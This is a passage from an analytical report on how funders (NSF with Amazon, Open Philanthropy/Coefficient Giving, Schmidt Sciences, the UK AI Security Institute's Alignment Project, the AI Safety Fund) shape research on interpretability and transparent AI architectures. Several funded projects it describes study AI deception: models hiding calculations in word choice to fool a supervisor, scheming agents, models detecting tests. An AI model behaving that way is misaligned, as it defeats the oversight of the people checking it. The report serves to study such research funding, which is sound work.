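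"Trustworthy AI" is a broad theme. Of the 2026 teams, one is studying how local governments put AI principles into practice, another is analysing how people express trust in AI in writing, and a third is developing a certificate in responsible AI for public health. The team whose work is closest to XAI is studying whether explanations that fit people's values restore trust after an AI failure better than detailed technical information does. Only the fifth team is building an AI system, a faster and more reliable vision-language model for drones, and its stated aims do not include making the model readable.

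These grants come to less than 3% of the institute's $20 million, so they are a poor guide to the rest of its research. But they show that a topic can change when funders delegate. NSF and its partner agency chose trustworthiness as the topic, and the institute interpreted it in ways that had little to do with model design.

Capital One and Intel were also partners in a later $100 million round, which supported five institutes and a central hub. The subjects included new materials, drug development, classroom teaching and AI assistants. NSF's announcement doesn't give the companies' shares of the money or their role, if any, in choosing the institutes, so the label "public-private" could mean anything from a small donation to real influence over the choice.

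### Can a sponsor shape a field by choosing the topic?

The Amazon programme drew objections before its first deadline for full proposals. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that technology companies were trying to shape the debate on AI ethics. His other examples included Facebook's investment in an ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and Google's short-lived ethics board. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* quotes his demand that organisations working on fair AI "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society".

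Peer review in NSF's programme answers only part of the objection. Reviewers choose among the proposals that a call attracts, so anyone who helps to write the call has already narrowed the choice. Joint funding can magnify this effect. The dispute depends heavily on how NSF would have spent its $10 million without Amazon's offer. If NSF would have funded different questions, the offer redirected public money as well as Amazon's own, but if it would have spent the same amount on fairness anyway, Amazon only made the field bigger.

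The wording of the calls partly supports the critics. NSF and Amazon wanted AI systems that people would readily accept and deploy, and expected the projects to broaden acceptance of AI. Projects had to show "computational innovation" and have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. Those requirements would have suited a computer scientist with a method for making criminal risk scores fairer much better than a legal scholar who suspected that courts shouldn't use such scores at all.

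Other parts of the calls were less comfortable for a company that sells AI. NSF invited proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which would mean no product could satisfy them all. It also invited methods for detecting bias in systems already in use.

In a reply to Benkler sent to AIwire, NSF repeated that Amazon would not select projects and that Amazon's researchers could advise a team only with the team's consent. NSF also described the research as pre-competitive, with open results that would benefit many organisations besides Amazon. This is a good answer to the fear that Amazon would favour friendly researchers or keep their findings to itself. But NSF also said that an advantage of partnerships is that they bring "pressing, real-world" challenges to university researchers. A company that supplies the challenges is helping to set the agenda, so NSF came close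 to agreeing with its critics that Amazon would influence the choice of topic, though they disagreed about whether that was welcome.

Kautz told Nextgov that NSF had already been funding research on fairness "for some time", so Amazon did not create the agency's interest. He also said that the response to the calls had grown and that the topics had broadened to include language, computer vision and criminal justice. The growth could mean that Amazon's money drew researchers in, but Kautz took it as a sign of rising interest in fairness, which could have happened without Amazon. He offered no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

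*The Grey Hoodie Project*, a broader and more critical study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It finds that technology company funding was common among computer scientists at four leading universities, and argues that it could influence the questions researchers ask. But common funding doesn't prove influence, because companies may pick people who already work on subjects they like, in which case much of the same research would have gone ahead anyway.

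The tobacco comparison also fits some research better than others. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, while a company that funds work on faster chips has no such conclusion to defend. Company funding of fairness research is more worrying because a finding of bias can drive away customers.

SLES is a reason to doubt the stronger versions of the objection. Its donors helped set the goals and watched the review, yet most of the winners applied the established methods of their own fields. A sponsor's topic determines what is eligible, but what gets funded also depends on which researchers are available to apply and what evidence reviewers want from them. Choosing the topic gives a sponsor less control than the critics feared, but still some, particularly when no other programme is funding the questions that the call leaves out.

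Benkler wanted governments not only to keep companies out of selection but also to demand that they share data with publicly funded researchers, in protected databases. For interpretability, the equivalent would be access to the internals of closed models. Amazon's programme required neither. Under its 2019 terms, Amazon could provide teams with prototypes and computing, but by 2021 it could only refer them to what was publicly available. A company could therefore help pay for research on explaining AI systems without giving the researchers access to its own.

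## How do foundations choose between studying existing models and designing new ones?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, let NSF choose which projects to fund under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In the foundation's own calls for proposals, its staff chose, and they strongly favored studying the kinds of models that companies already build. Their 2021 call suggested only interpretability projects on neural networks as they are. In 2025 they listed transparent architectures as a topic but advised applicants to choose another. Schmidt Sciences, a newer foundation, has also concentrated on existing models, with calls for proposals on testing them and detecting deception by them.

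### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over at most two years. Alignment is the problem of building very capable AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Open Philanthropy's staff focused on a future in which developers build advanced AI from large neural networks. This focus favoured studying such networks over designing alternatives to them.

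Interpretability was one of four research directions, and by it the staff meant mechanistic interpretability. A team might match small structures inside a network to algorithms people could understand, or study units that respond to several unrelated features. The staff particularly wanted methods that would work on larger models. They hoped to find failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model behaving well in training but pursuing a different goal in unfamiliar situations.

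Applicants described their project in two to five pages and had to explain how success would make it less likely that people lose control to AI. Winners had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, a lighter requirement than DARPA's monthly reports. Open Philanthropy would also pay for access to OpenAI's larger models through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model, and in this case adjust it, without seeing its weights.

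The awards followed in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737. Six of them worked on interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. Equal shares would have given these six about $4.2 million in total, but the actual grants may have varied a lot.

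The reported total can change even after awards are completed. An older version of the same Open Philanthropy page, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives $14,459,002 and doesn't include Ganguli or Belinkov. Another Open Philanthropy version gives $15,700,072. The current figure dates from May 2025, three years after the award date.

### A bigger call with a shorter form

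Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) forecast spending of about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover anything from computing bills to starting a new research organisation.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. Staff then invited promising applicants to send research plans and a budget. They might decide on a small grant after a short video call, while a larger one meant more discussion of the staff's main doubts. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Applications closed in April 2025, though staff accepted late ones until July and held them to a higher standard.

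Applying to Open Philanthropy took very little effort, which suited a funder that was partly trying to find out how much demand there was. But its choice of what to fund depended more on what its staff understood than it does at NSF, where several outside experts read each proposal. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and said the list did not rank what was objectively most important.

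Open Philanthropy starred eight of the research areas to show that its staff were especially eager to fund them, and marked three with a dagger to show a high bar for funding. Only one of the seven areas under model transparency had a star. It covered practical uses of "white-box" techniques, which draw on a model's internals. Applicants had to compare the best such technique with the best "black-box" one, which uses only inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy had seen few cases where interpretability did better. In one study it cited, adjusting features found by a sparse autoencoder reduced a model's bias no more than carefully worded prompts did.

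"More transparent architectures" had a dagger.

### What an architecture proposal had to show

Open Philanthropy saw a trade-off in how closely new designs should resemble today's leading models. Lessons from a similar design are more likely to apply to those models, and the design is more likely to become competitive, but one that departs further could be much easier to understand. The staff would consider different balances between these benefits, as long as a design didn't sacrifice more of one than the other required. Designs didn't have to compete with the leading models, because a simpler, readable model could also serve as a stand-in for studying an opaque one.

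Some of the suggested projects were modest changes to the standard design. Researchers could try to eliminate superposition, make the network easier to analyse mathematically, or divide it into modules and train each one to be readable. They could also try to separate simple computation from sophisticated computation by penalising the network during training for doing work in later layers than necessary. Simple computations, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, would then happen in the first few layers. The late layers would contain only computations that need many steps, and researchers could study those on their own.

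A more radical suggestion was to replace part of the network with questions in plain language:

1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer, which gives them a list of candidate features, and generate a description of each one automatically.
2. They remove the layers before that point. In their place, another language model reads the text and answers a question about each feature, such as whether the passage is in French.
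3. The autoencoder converts the answers back into the kind of numbers that the remaining layers expect.
4. The researchers train the remaining layers further to recover some of the lost performance.

At that point in the network, a person could read every question and answer, and changing an answer would change what the later layers received. But the model answering the questions would still be opaque, and the method would take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the text is 500 tokens long (both numbers are invented). Asking about every feature at every token would take 5 million answers for one pass through the network, and training takes a great many passes.

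Open Philanthropy's summary of its call singled out natural-language queries as a method of special interest. In the detailed guidance, however, it judged that such projects were probably too expensive as it then imagined them, and it wanted only versions that solved this problem. An applicant who read only the summary could have used all 300 words on an idea that the guidance had nearly ruled out.

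Each project had to lead eventually to a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, because an approach that makes toy models readable may not work on real ones. Pythia-70m is a very small research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI. It has about 70 million weights, while Guide Labs' transparent model has more than 100 times as many. Pythia-70m can continue a sentence in more or less grammatical English, but it is too limited to be useful as an assistant.

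Because the requirement set a level of ability rather than a model size, a less efficient design would cost more to meet it. If training an ordinary model to this level cost $1,000 (another invented figure), a design that needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, as OpenAI later reported for its sparse models, would cost $100,000 to $1 million. The staff asked applicants to estimate how much computing they needed to learn whether the idea worked at all, and how much to learn whether it could compete. For a large project, the staff might also apply their criteria for "moonshots", or entirely new approaches to alignment.

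A model that met the minimum would have shown that the design could handle ordinary text, but not whether it would work in a model a thousand times larger. The minimum was therefore a reasonable entry requirement but a weak test of the design's promise.

Researchers also had to investigate whether their model was more interpretable than existing ones. If the change to the architecture was small, they could apply an established interpretability method to both the new model and a conventional one, and compare the results. OpenAI later compared its sparse models with ordinary ones in a similar way. If the change was larger, the established method might not apply. Researchers could then look for behaviours that were easier to explain in the new model or, better still, for a practical task on which interpretability had become more useful.

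Open Philanthropy would not accept a change of notation alone as progress. A team might rewrite part of a model as English sentences or as a logic circuit, but sentences can also describe matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, and reading millions of them would not help anyone understand the model. This condition is stricter than it looks, because many designs are transparent mainly in that each piece is readable.

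### Was the high bar justified?

Open Philanthropy said it used the dagger because it thought the topic had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones.

Superposition had tended to survive attempts to prevent it, which supports the first reason. Timing also supports studying existing models. In early 2025 the staff thought that AI might do most knowledge work tasks within a few years. On that schedule, the systems that most need checking will be ordinary neural networks, because inventing a new architecture, scaling it up and persuading companies to adopt it would take too long. A better monitor for existing models could be useful straight away.

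The second reason also has some merit. An intellectually attractive topic draws many proposals, and reviewers who can't judge the substance are likely to reward good writing. Reviewing these proposals also leaves them less time for subjects they know.

But elsewhere in the call, the staff starred practical uses of interpretability despite a similar weakness, admitting that interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods. Cost explains part of the difference in treatment. An experiment on an existing model is cheap and quickly shows whether the idea works, whereas an architecture team has to build a model first. That is a good reason to start architecture teams on small grants, but a weaker reason to steer them to another topic.

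The poor track record also came from a modest number of attempts, in an area that companies have little commercial reason to fund. A grant is most likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen under those conditions. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way about a neighbouring topic, "externalizing reasoning", which means training a model to do more of its thinking in written steps. It required proposals on that topic to go further than commercial researchers already had an incentive to go. Its entry on architecture had no such condition.

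A lack of expertise is easier to fix than a bad research topic. Open Philanthropy had already made a $230,000 grant to Leap Labs mainly because an external technical adviser recommended it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, and it could have recruited similar advisers for architecture. The two reasons are also hard to reconcile, since staff who doubt that they can recognise a good proposal will struggle to estimate how many good ones there are. And if the strongest researchers took the advice to apply under another heading, the remaining proposals would have made the topic look worse than it was.

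The high bar was a defensible use of limited attention for a single five-month call. It would be harder to defend as a standing policy, particularly since Guide Labs and OpenAI have built transparent language models. More money does not remove the obstacle, though. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking named staff time as the main constraint, and an unfamiliar topic takes a lot of it. The foundation does have some relevant knowledge in-house, since Jake Mendel, one of its programme officers for technical AI safety, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research and mentors people on interpretability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Expertise in reading trained networks is a reasonable start, though not quite the same as knowing how to design new ones.

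Applicants could also get around the dagger. They could propose to train models that reason in writing, or to reverse-engineer tiny language models with altered architectures, and neither area had a high bar for funding. A careful applicant could therefore have done small-scale design work under one of these headings.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy had funded at least one architecture project before it raised its standard for funding them. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* records a $100,000 grant in March 2023 for Alex Tamkin to lead work on a more interpretable neural network architecture. The 2025 call cites research by Tamkin and colleagues as an example of how to attack superposition, so the staff evidently valued some work in the area.

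Grants for interpretability in general were larger:

- Northeastern University received $562,128 over two years for Bau to continue work on large language models, after the award from the 2021 call.
- Atticus Geiger's research group received $737,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*. The money also paid for course materials and a mentorship programme.
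- Harvard received $1 million over two years, in January 2024, for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas (Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*).
- Stanford received $743,500 in April 2025 for research led by Christopher Potts (Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*).

With Leap Labs, these total about $3.3 million, roughly 33 times the architecture grant. The ratio is only rough because the list is far from complete. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025 alone.

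Timaeus is a research group that began by studying how structure develops inside a network during training. It received two grants from the foundation in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

A more recent grant comes closer to design. The University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026) describes a $270,000 project on chain-of-thought reasoning, the written steps a model produces before it answers. Wiegreffe's team will measure how many of these steps a model needs as problems get harder. It will also hide some steps from a supervisor to find out when supervision starts to fail.

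The team also plans to try training methods that disable certain internal pathways, so that the model can solve complex problems only by writing out its reasoning. If that works, the model's answers will depend on the readable text, as they should in a transparent architecture. The project will also study an obvious way this could fail, in which the model hides calculations in its choice of words while appearing to give an ordinary explanation.

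No public description links the Stanford or Maryland grant to the 2025 call. The $40 million is a forecast staff made before any applications arrived, so quoting it as the amount researchers received would be a mistake.

Coefficient Giving's overall totals do not give a separate figure for interpretability. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of this money depends on later events. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Timaeus has since joined. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. Resolution intends to run small and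 medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so even this grant is unlikely to produce a transparent model at a realistic scale.

### Schmidt Sciences and the hunt for deception

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In February 2025, it announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Schmidt Sciences later reported that it had awarded the projects more than $10 million, consistent with the announcement. The average award was about $370,000, but Ohio State University's *Event Recap* mentions one of $500,000 and another of $92,364.

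The awards came with computing from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and API access from OpenAI. These suited projects that test how models behave. They meet fewer of the needs of interpretability research, because an API ordinarily doesn't give access to a model's internals, so a team would have to use the computing on a model with public weights.

Schmidt Sciences issued two further calls in 2026. One, on the science of trustworthy AI, covers how models come to pursue the wrong goals, how to measure and correct this, and how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. It includes questions about how architecture shapes what a model learns, and about when changing a model's internal features works better than further training on its behaviour. A team could use a transparent design to investigate either question, but designing one is not a goal of the call.

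The other call, for a pilot programme on interpretability, is much narrower. Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer the models away from it. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best.

| Call | Size of each award | Length | Support besides cash | Transparent architectures |
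|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $1 million | Up to 2 years | None listed; grants could pay for model access | Not among the suggested projects |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | Usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | None listed; grants could pay for computing and model access | Listed, with a high bar |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 1 to 3 years | Computing, software engineers, API credits | No dedicated topic |
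| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Computing, software engineers, API credits | Only for work on deception |

Schmidt Sciences offers more generous access to computing. Researchers could request time on the foundation's own computers or money to buy computing elsewhere. But the foundation caps indirect costs, the share that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 10%. US universities usually charge far more than that on federal grants, so a university may have to cover some of the project's indirect costs itself.

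Staff and external reviewers judge the proposals together, which partly addresses Open Philanthropy's concern about expertise. The two 2026 calls set a size for each award but no total budget. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in the summer. It also suggested, without committing to it, that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot could lead to a significantly larger investment.

The pilot's main test, similar to the one in Open Philanthropy's starred area, is whether a new tool outperforms methods that don't use the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences excluded work on better sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also measured whether the improvement helped with monitoring or steering. It also excluded studies of whether transparent reasoning helps people work with AI, unless they assessed deception too. It welcomed negative results showing that ordinary training consistently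 beats interpretability-based steering. This is unusual, and it is useful because good scores in this field can mean little.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams that tests whether anyone can detect deceptive reasoning in a language model. The blue teams don't know in advance which deceptive behaviours they are looking for. This guards against a common weakness of interpretability studies, in which researchers already know what they hope to find and stop when they find it.

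A transparent architecture could in principle do well on such a test, because its builders could check its answers against its readable concepts. But the model would have to be capable of misleading someone in a realistic setting. A model that barely met Open Philanthropy's minimum would be far too weak, so a group with a promising small design would have to find the money to scale it up before showing a funder like Schmidt Sciences that it helps.

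## How does a fund pooled by governments, companies and charities work?

Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. Other backers include the Canadian government, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers apply once, and the institute organises the assessment for all the funders. The fund grew from just over £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million in February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 projects. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and issue grants on its own terms, so the money is only loosely pooled.

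### Where the £27 million came from

The UK government launched the fund with nine partners besides the institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a figure only for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. On the same day, the Government of Canada (2025) announced a CAN$1 million contribution and put the whole fund at CAN$29 million, or £15.9 million. At that exchange rate, Canada's share was about £550,000.

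It is unclear whether the launch total included the AWS credits. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, described £15 million as money to distribute to research proposals and mentioned a computing budget separately, which suggests the credits were extra. If the total did include them, the fund began with about £11 million in cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also providing computing.

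Another £12 million followed in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute gave no amounts for the other new partners. One of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, was helping to administer OpenAI's grant, so it may be listed as a partner for that work rather than for contributing money.

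| Funder | Joined | Amount disclosed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million | Grant |
| Canada | July 2025 | CAN$1 million (about £550,000) | Grant |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million | Computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | None | Computing, according to Transformer |
| UK public bodies, including the institute | July 2025 | None | Grants from the UK science department; otherwise not stated |
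| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | None | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | None | Not stated |

The OpenAI and Canadian grants add up to about £6.2 million, less than a quarter of the total. The published figures therefore don't show whether taxpayers, charities or AI companies paid for most of the fund.

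The institute also advertised venture capital, meaning that private investors might put money into a start-up in exchange for part of the company. It stated no amount, and the February announcements don't mention any investments. This kind of funding is relevant because start-ups such as Guide Labs do some of the work on transparent architectures. Some of the funders would consider companies, but a company could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain UK grants over three years. Investors will want a product that sells, which a readable model may not be.

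### One application, separate budgets

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) handled Canada's contribution. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR chose to support four projects, all in Canada. Each receives CAN$165,000 for a year, plus computing and expert support, and might get a second year. The first-year awards total CAN$660,000. If the rest of CIFAR's $1M commitment also goes to awards at the same rate, it will extend only two of the four projects.

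Canada's money thus stayed in Canada, while the UK science department is paying for five researchers to work for two years at a German institute, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A government that needs to show voters a domestic benefit can join a fund like this without giving up control of its budget. The drawback is that a Canadian proposal may have a better chance than an equally strong one from a country that contributed nothing. The 60 winning projects came from only 8 countries, although institutions in 42 had applied.

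The institute's standard grant agreement is not open to negotiation, but other funders may set different terms. Researchers own what they invent, and the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others. The institute said it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder. NSF and Amazon required open-source code, whereas a team could build a transparent model with Alignment Project money and keep the code private if its funder agreed.

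The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A university can easily cover a month's salaries while it waits to be paid, but a two-person nonprofit may struggle. The institute would consider paying in advance only in exceptional cases. Projects were supposed to last 6 to 24 months, which is long enough to test a small new architecture, but perhaps not to scale it up.

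### Who set the agenda

The institute wrote the research agenda, which covered how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Work on a new architecture could fit the part about design. The Alignment Project said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates when it introduced the agenda.

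Many of the fund's research topics were theoretical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the list, which starts with information theory and cryptography and places interpretability eighth, after computational complexity, game theory and several other subjects. The topics are ordered from theoretical to empirical, not by importance. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute also cautioned against treating the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of priority, and welcomed projects outside the list.

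A fund looking for neglected subjects has some reason to give less attention to interpretability, which AI companies already pay for, and more to transparent architectures, which far fewer funders support. However, transparent architectures did not get their own heading.

The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers help guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, and Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board. One adviser works at Google DeepMind, although Google is not among the funders. The institute has not said that the advisers vote on applications.

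### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out five criteria, and failing any one of them was enough for rejection. A project had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and the team had to be able to deliver it within a reasonable budget.

At the first stage, applicants submitted a short expression of interest. Members of the institute's research staff, called research sponsors, judged its quality and shortlisted 101 applications, at most 12.6% of those submitted. The published timetable left only a week between the deadline and the results of this stage.

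Each shortlisted team then spent three to four weeks with a research sponsor, improving its plan, its budget and its account of how the work would make AI safer. The sponsor took no part in the final assessment, so that nobody could argue for a proposal they had helped to write. A separate panel of experts reviewed the full applications, and a selection board chose 60 of the 101 (59%). The overall success rate for applicants was at most 7.5%.

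Of the roughly 740 rejections, about 700, or 94%, came at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. The panel protected the finalists from favouritism, but the institute's own staff had chosen those finalists based on a short form. This method is closer to Open Philanthropy's than to NSF's, and it puts unfamiliar architectures at the same disadvantage as Open Philanthropy's does.

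Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000. But the UK AI Security Institute has described the sum inconsistently. In February it said the money was "available", with a second round still to come, while *The Alignment Project*, which it published later, describes the money as awarded in the first round. If some of the money was for later projects, or part of it was provided as computing, the average cash grant was smaller.

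### What OpenAI's money changed

OpenAI joined after the experts had done their reviews. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The money was meant to let the fund pay for more approved projects in that round. At £450,000 each, it would pay for about 12.

This is unusually good evidence of additionality. All the projects had passed review. Before the new partners joined, the fund had little more than £15 million, enough for about 33 projects of average size. Some of the other 27 would probably not have been funded unless the institute had found another donor or made every grant smaller. The estimate does not account for whether the researchers could have raised the money elsewhere.

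OpenAI's statement about selection is believable because of the timing. Funders who joined earlier had more opportunity to influence the choice, since each could score applications by its own criteria. The institute has not published those criteria or explained how much the scores counted. The statement also doesn't cover the agenda, which critics of corporate funding care about most. Kolter was already advising on the agenda when OpenAI announced its grant, although that doesn't mean he steered it in the company's favour.

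In explaining why it gave money, OpenAI argued that AI companies are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore concepts and theories, including ideas that would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Transparent architectures are among those ideas, but testing one at a realistic size also takes a lot of computing. This division of labour could easily leave nobody responsible for testing them.

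### How many projects concern interpretability?

Announcements by the institute, CIFAR and three other research institutions describe eleven of the funded projects. Only one of the eleven, LawZero's Scientist AI, has a stated aim of helping people inspect or understand a model's internal workings or reasoning, whether by studying an existing model or by designing a new one.

Under a looser rule, a project by Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto might also count. Kahn plans to generate training data from simulated physics, where researchers know exactly which underlying quantities produced the data. They can then test whether a model has learned those quantities, which is hard to do with ordinary text because nobody knows the right answer.

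The other nine projects are less closely related to transparent architectures. They include an estimate of how often very rare failures occur in language models, a study of whether models can tell that they are being tested, and work on game theory for groups of AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences. Economists lead two more of the projects. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) describes one of these, on trust between people and AI.

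Surya Ganguli, one of the researchers Open Philanthropy funded for interpretability in 2022, is working with Eva Silverstein at Stanford to test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. This would make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce, which could make AI safer without making the finished model easier to interpret.

CIFAR's programme directors said the four Canadian projects would help make AI "interpretable", but Brooks's summaries don't give that as an aim for any of them, so we can learn little from that word about what a grant pays for.

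One in eleven is not an estimate for all 60 projects, because the institute picked three of its examples to show the range of the portfolio, and universities announce their own staff's grants. Several of the other 49 or so projects could be about interpretability.

### Scientist AI

LawZero is a nonprofit developing what it calls a safe-by-design AI system. The grant supports work on how the system judges the reliability of information and on making its reasoning easier to inspect.

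For the first of these, a "contextualization" system records where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. For example, a forum user might write that a certain drug cures migraines. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this. A model given the source as well could instead learn that an anonymous user claimed the drug cures migraines, which may be true even if the drug is useless. The institute hopes this will help the model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy bad behaviour from human writing.

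The system splits its reasoning between two components that communicate in ordinary language. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them. If asked about a drug, the first might write that it reduces the number of migraines and cite a clinical trial. The second might reply that the trial lasted only a week, so it can't support a claim about long-term use. A person could read the exchange and see why the system rejected the hypothesis.

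LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. A checker with its own goals would have a reason to approve false hypotheses that advanced them.

The institute's short description doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this is a transparent architecture. If the checker sees only the written hypothesis, the answer depends on that text, as a transparent architecture requires. If the components also exchange unreadable numbers, the text may merely accompany the process that produces the answer. Even when the components exchange only text, a reader can see what they send each other but not the computation inside each one. The proposer could also learn to phrase its hypotheses in ways that sway the checker for reasons a human reader would miss.

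Scientist AI is still a more ambitious design than most grant programmes have supported, and the Alignment Project's grant shows that a broad agenda can include new architectures. The institute did not publish the size of the grant. Its announcement names Bengio as LawZero's founder but does not mention that he advises the fund. The institute's rules said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but the announcement would have been better with a sentence on how it did so in this case.

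### The second round

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* repeated this. According to a later notice on the fund's website, applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

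It sends researchers to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. A version of that page with dates from 2025 describes only two older schemes, so it doesn't show whether a successor has opened. The Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for AI safety and security research. Systemic Safety Grants had closed to applicants after selecting 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse.

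Unlike the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund required applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, a condition known as additionality. Applicants have a strong incentive to say their research qualifies, so reviewers need to check the claim, but the condition at least gives them a reason to do so.

The delay matters more for architecture teams than for most others. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. A team with a promising small model also needs a second, larger grant, and it can't plan on getting one from a fund that may not hold another round.

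### A fund without a government in charge

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with money from companies and philanthropists. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founding members of an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum. The philanthropists were Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The fund has a little over $10 million, less than a third of the Alignment Project's total.

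The Meridian Institute managed the money until the Forum took over, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. This weakened the fund's independence, because the companies that build many advanced AI models now run it through their own association, and one of its purposes is to support independent evaluations of such models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* refers to a "rigorous review process" without saying who the reviewers were. The Alignment Project's process has gaps too, but applicants could at least read the criteria and see which stages the institute's staff controlled.

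The announcement covers 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, or at least $455,000 on average. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, so the success rate was at most 11%, somewhat higher than the Alignment Project's. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-generated images.

None of the 11 project titles mentions interpretability or a new model design. Apollo Research's project is about "black box" monitors, which watch for scheming by AI agents without examining their internals. Most of the others test what models can do or how people might misuse them. The fund also gave grants to an earlier group of winners, which these 11 projects don't include. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. This will suit a new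 test or monitoring tool much better than an architecture that might take years to validate.

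## How is AI Forge run?

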